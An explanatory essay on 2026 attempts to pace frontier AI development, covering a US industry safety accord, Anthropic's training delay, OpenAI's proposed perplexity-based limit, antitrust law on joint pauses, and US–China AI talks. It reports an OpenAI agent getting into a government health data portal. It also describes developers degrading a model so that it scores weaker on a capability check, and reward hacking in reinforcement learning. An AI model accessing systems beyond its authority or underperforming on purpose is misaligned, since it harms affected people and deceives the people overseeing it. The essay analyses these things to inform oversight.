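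- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board directors who receive the reports

Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and mentioned a possible ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but named no members. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it a starting point for industry-wide standards. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign.

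The sharpest criticism came from a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which negotiates security agreements with companies. US law requires those agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the former official points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls. A government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody can prove that a company failed to believe something. The word "will" appears once, where the companies promise to meet regularly and set standards. The text doesn't change their commercial reasons for pushing ahead. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, written for Axios, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as letting companies carry on, sound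 optimistic and police themselves.

The four layers would still be an improvement for a company that lacks them. But three of them are inside the company, and the company would presumably choose and pay the auditor, so the layers are far from independent. If the chief executive wants a problem kept quiet, everyone who might report it faces the same pressure. The Accord also doesn't require companies to publish, so researchers couldn't repeat the 2025 scoring exercise.

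The agreement's most useful part may be the plan to write standards, which the signatories say could later become law. It is uncertain whether outsiders could read such rules. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, Nolan (2026) reported in August that the White House had met the leading developers to clear up confusion about how it regulates frontier models, while keeping the rules secret. Smaller developers complained. A secret rule can bind the companies that know it, but it can't reassure their rivals, particularly foreign governments.

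### Slowing down alone, or only together

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused. That same year, Anthropic adopted a policy of holding back models that its safety measures couldn't handle, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that unconditional pledge in February 2026, and no outsider had standing to object.

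Anthropic's offer to slow down if its rivals verifiably do the same is much easier to keep than a promise to pause alone, but it may never take effect. If five rivals each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the condition, the chance of all five meeting it would be 33%. Adding three Chinese developers with the same odds would lower it to 17%. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post by a sceptical software engineer, calls the offer a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep, because some rival will always refuse.

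Promises can also fail when everyone is sincere. Suppose all six companies promise to slow down once the others have. They would keep that promise if they all slowed down, but also if they all carried on at full speed, since each would still be waiting for the others. Either one company has to slow down first or they all have to do it together. They could name a date on which all would stop, and let everyone resume two weeks later if any of them hadn't. A company that stopped in good faith would then risk losing two weeks, which is less than some have already given up voluntarily.

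On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a unilateral delay in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) its next model. To improve security and alignment, it moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that Amodei called this a substantial concession, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones, except for safety work.

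Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know. Only Anthropic saw the original date, will see the new run begin, and decides what counts as safety work. Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime, including two new models on 9 November.

According to the same post, Anthropic had already disclosed on 26 October, in the prospectus for its stock market listing, a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits and penalties, so even this critic believes that Anthropic really did delay something. Securities law is the closest thing to an enforcer in this case. It can't make Anthropic wait until January, but it does make lying about the wait expensive. Other developers could also put their safety commitments in documents where a false statement has legal consequences.

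According to the prospectus, the delay was meant to protect the weights from theft. A company has plenty of reason to do that anyway, so some of the delay may be the kind of shallow restraint that needs no enforcement. Investors did not visibly punish the company for the delay. WPXI reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day, but index funds also had to buy them that afternoon, and nobody can separate the two effects.

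Outside evaluators have examined a developer's internal work when the developer invited them. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, review internal data and interview staff, and METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Publishing that estimate must have been awkward while promising to slow down, which makes the arrangement more credible. In December, *AI #197*, an issue of thezvi's weekly round-up of AI news, noted that OpenAI had said it would also admit evaluators in some form. Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators with employee-like access. As long as access is voluntary, a company with something to hide can refuse it.

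### A speed limit measured in perplexity

In November OpenAI proposed a limit that all developers could share. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that perplexity tracks progress better than most tests do. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average loss over a large body of unseen text is called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. By OpenAI's measurements, this loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8.

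Pachocki wants developers to agree not to go below a set loss until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked the idea to the Accord's promise to set standards. A week later, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it keeps making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow similar standards. Its pause in September was one of these decisions. Publishing the loss figures was meant as a first step, and it put OpenAI at some disadvantage because competitors can now see where it stands.

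The proposed rule is unfinished. Pachocki didn't set an initial limit or specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026, citing Reuters). Microsoft's AI chief objected that different companies' scores aren't directly comparable (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*). Companies use different test texts and divide words into tokens differently.

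Anthropic answered on 4 December with its own loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. The biggest is that it ignores everything that happens after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training rewards success, and this can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from a Chinese technology news site, lists Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability measured by an index that combines many tests:

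| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the stronger o3. It would also have pushed developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that flawed rewards in that stage can teach a model to chase scores or other bad aims.

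He also expects developers to game the number. A limit on capability is unusually easy to game because a developer only has to make a strong model look weak, whereas cheating on an ordinary benchmark requires making a weak model look strong. Suppose a developer takes a model with a loss of 0.80 and adds a step that moves a tenth of the probability from whatever the model predicts to random wrong tokens. Every correct token now gets 0.9 times its former probability, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss. The model would score 0.905, about the same as GPT-4o, but removing the step would restore its full capability. An inspector could easily catch this by running the real weights on a secret text, but could not catch it by relying on the developer's own report.

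Kaplan would instead combine several checks: tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measures of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors on site, and a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build the next one. This combination would be harder to game with a single trick, but it would also be harder to write as a rule, and five loosely defined measures would give the parties more to argue about than a single flawed measure.

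He also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took much less. Some proposed treaties would limit training compute to 10²⁷ FLOP, which wouldn't restrict any of those models. A site with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can be expected to find, could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about nine and a half months.

### The law against agreeing

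Even if the companies found a good yardstick and trusted each other's auditors, American law might still prevent a joint pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing benefits against harms, but they normally condemn an agreement to limit output without hearing any justification. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

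Felstead (2026) found in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. He started from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models. When a model fails, its developer pauses and the others stop work on similar models until somebody has fixed the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor who triggers the pauses, the companies have a reasonable defence, although one firm's failed test still holds back another firm's products. If they sign a formal pact with each other, they risk automatic condemnation.

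The features that make a pause believable also increase the legal risk. Commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defecting would all help a prosecutor prove that the companies had made an agreement. A pause meant to reassure governments and the public also has to be made openly, whereas Green and Porter's cartels could try to keep their deals secret.

Safety might not work as a defence to an antitrust claim. An association of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead acknowledges that a court might treat AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't party to any deal. But a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state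 attorneys general who needn't follow the federal government's lead. In the terms of the herders' game, the companies would be fined for joint restraint rather than for racing.

Federal agencies or Congress could remove much of the antitrust problem. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and they could state when they would weigh a safety pause's benefits against its harms. A statute requiring every developer to stop at a given threshold would be a cleaner solution, because developers wouldn't be conspiring by obeying it. Felstead thinks this is the least likely option in the near term. He also doesn't want a general exemption, since a few large AI companies might use it to fix prices.

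This puts some supporters of coordination in an awkward position. John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines, who signed the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, would rather the labs designed the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Under current law, that is riskier than having the government act first. OpenAI's limits may also be in a legal grey area. A developer that adopts a threshold on its own is fairly safe legally but free to drop it, and the more firmly developers all commit to the same threshold, the more it looks like a pact.

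### Washington and Beijing

Antitrust law doesn't restrict governments, but the two that matter most, the United States and China, have agreed on very little. After a summit in late September 2026, they said they would keep talking about advanced AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents to each other. American officials call the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue.

Most of the details are still missing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country first needs a domestic system that requires its companies to report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to share. He expects that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would qualify. Australia has already reported that an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings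 Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

An incident channel needs less enforcement than a limit on AI does. If an American agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital, Washington badly wants Beijing to know that it wasn't an attack, and Beijing wants to know that too. As in a stag hunt, both gain by cooperating. But governments are tempted to hide incidents the other side hasn't noticed, because reporting one reveals a weakness, and perhaps how advanced a system is, while keeping quiet carries no penalty. They will probably use the channel to report accidents that are already visible and leave many others unreported. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well it protects sensitive information.

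Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the two governments can achieve for now. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build a little confidence. The findings on treaties and socialization partly support that hope, though they come from treaties that governments had at least signed.

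The two presidents met again in November, around a regional summit in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. Two years earlier, President Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that in its published account of the meeting. The new understanding appears to cover far more decisions than the nuclear one, but the two sides appear to agree much less on what it means.

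Both armed forces have a reason to cheat on the agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents, and every human check takes time. He supports clear limits because he fears that commanders under pressure will otherwise come to rely on the machine's advice. Without a written text, neither side can cite a term that the other has broken. Even with one, they would have to define what counts as taking part in a decision. An officer who approves a recommended target every few seconds has arguably taken part in each decision, and no satellite or foreign inspector could tell whether he read what he approved.
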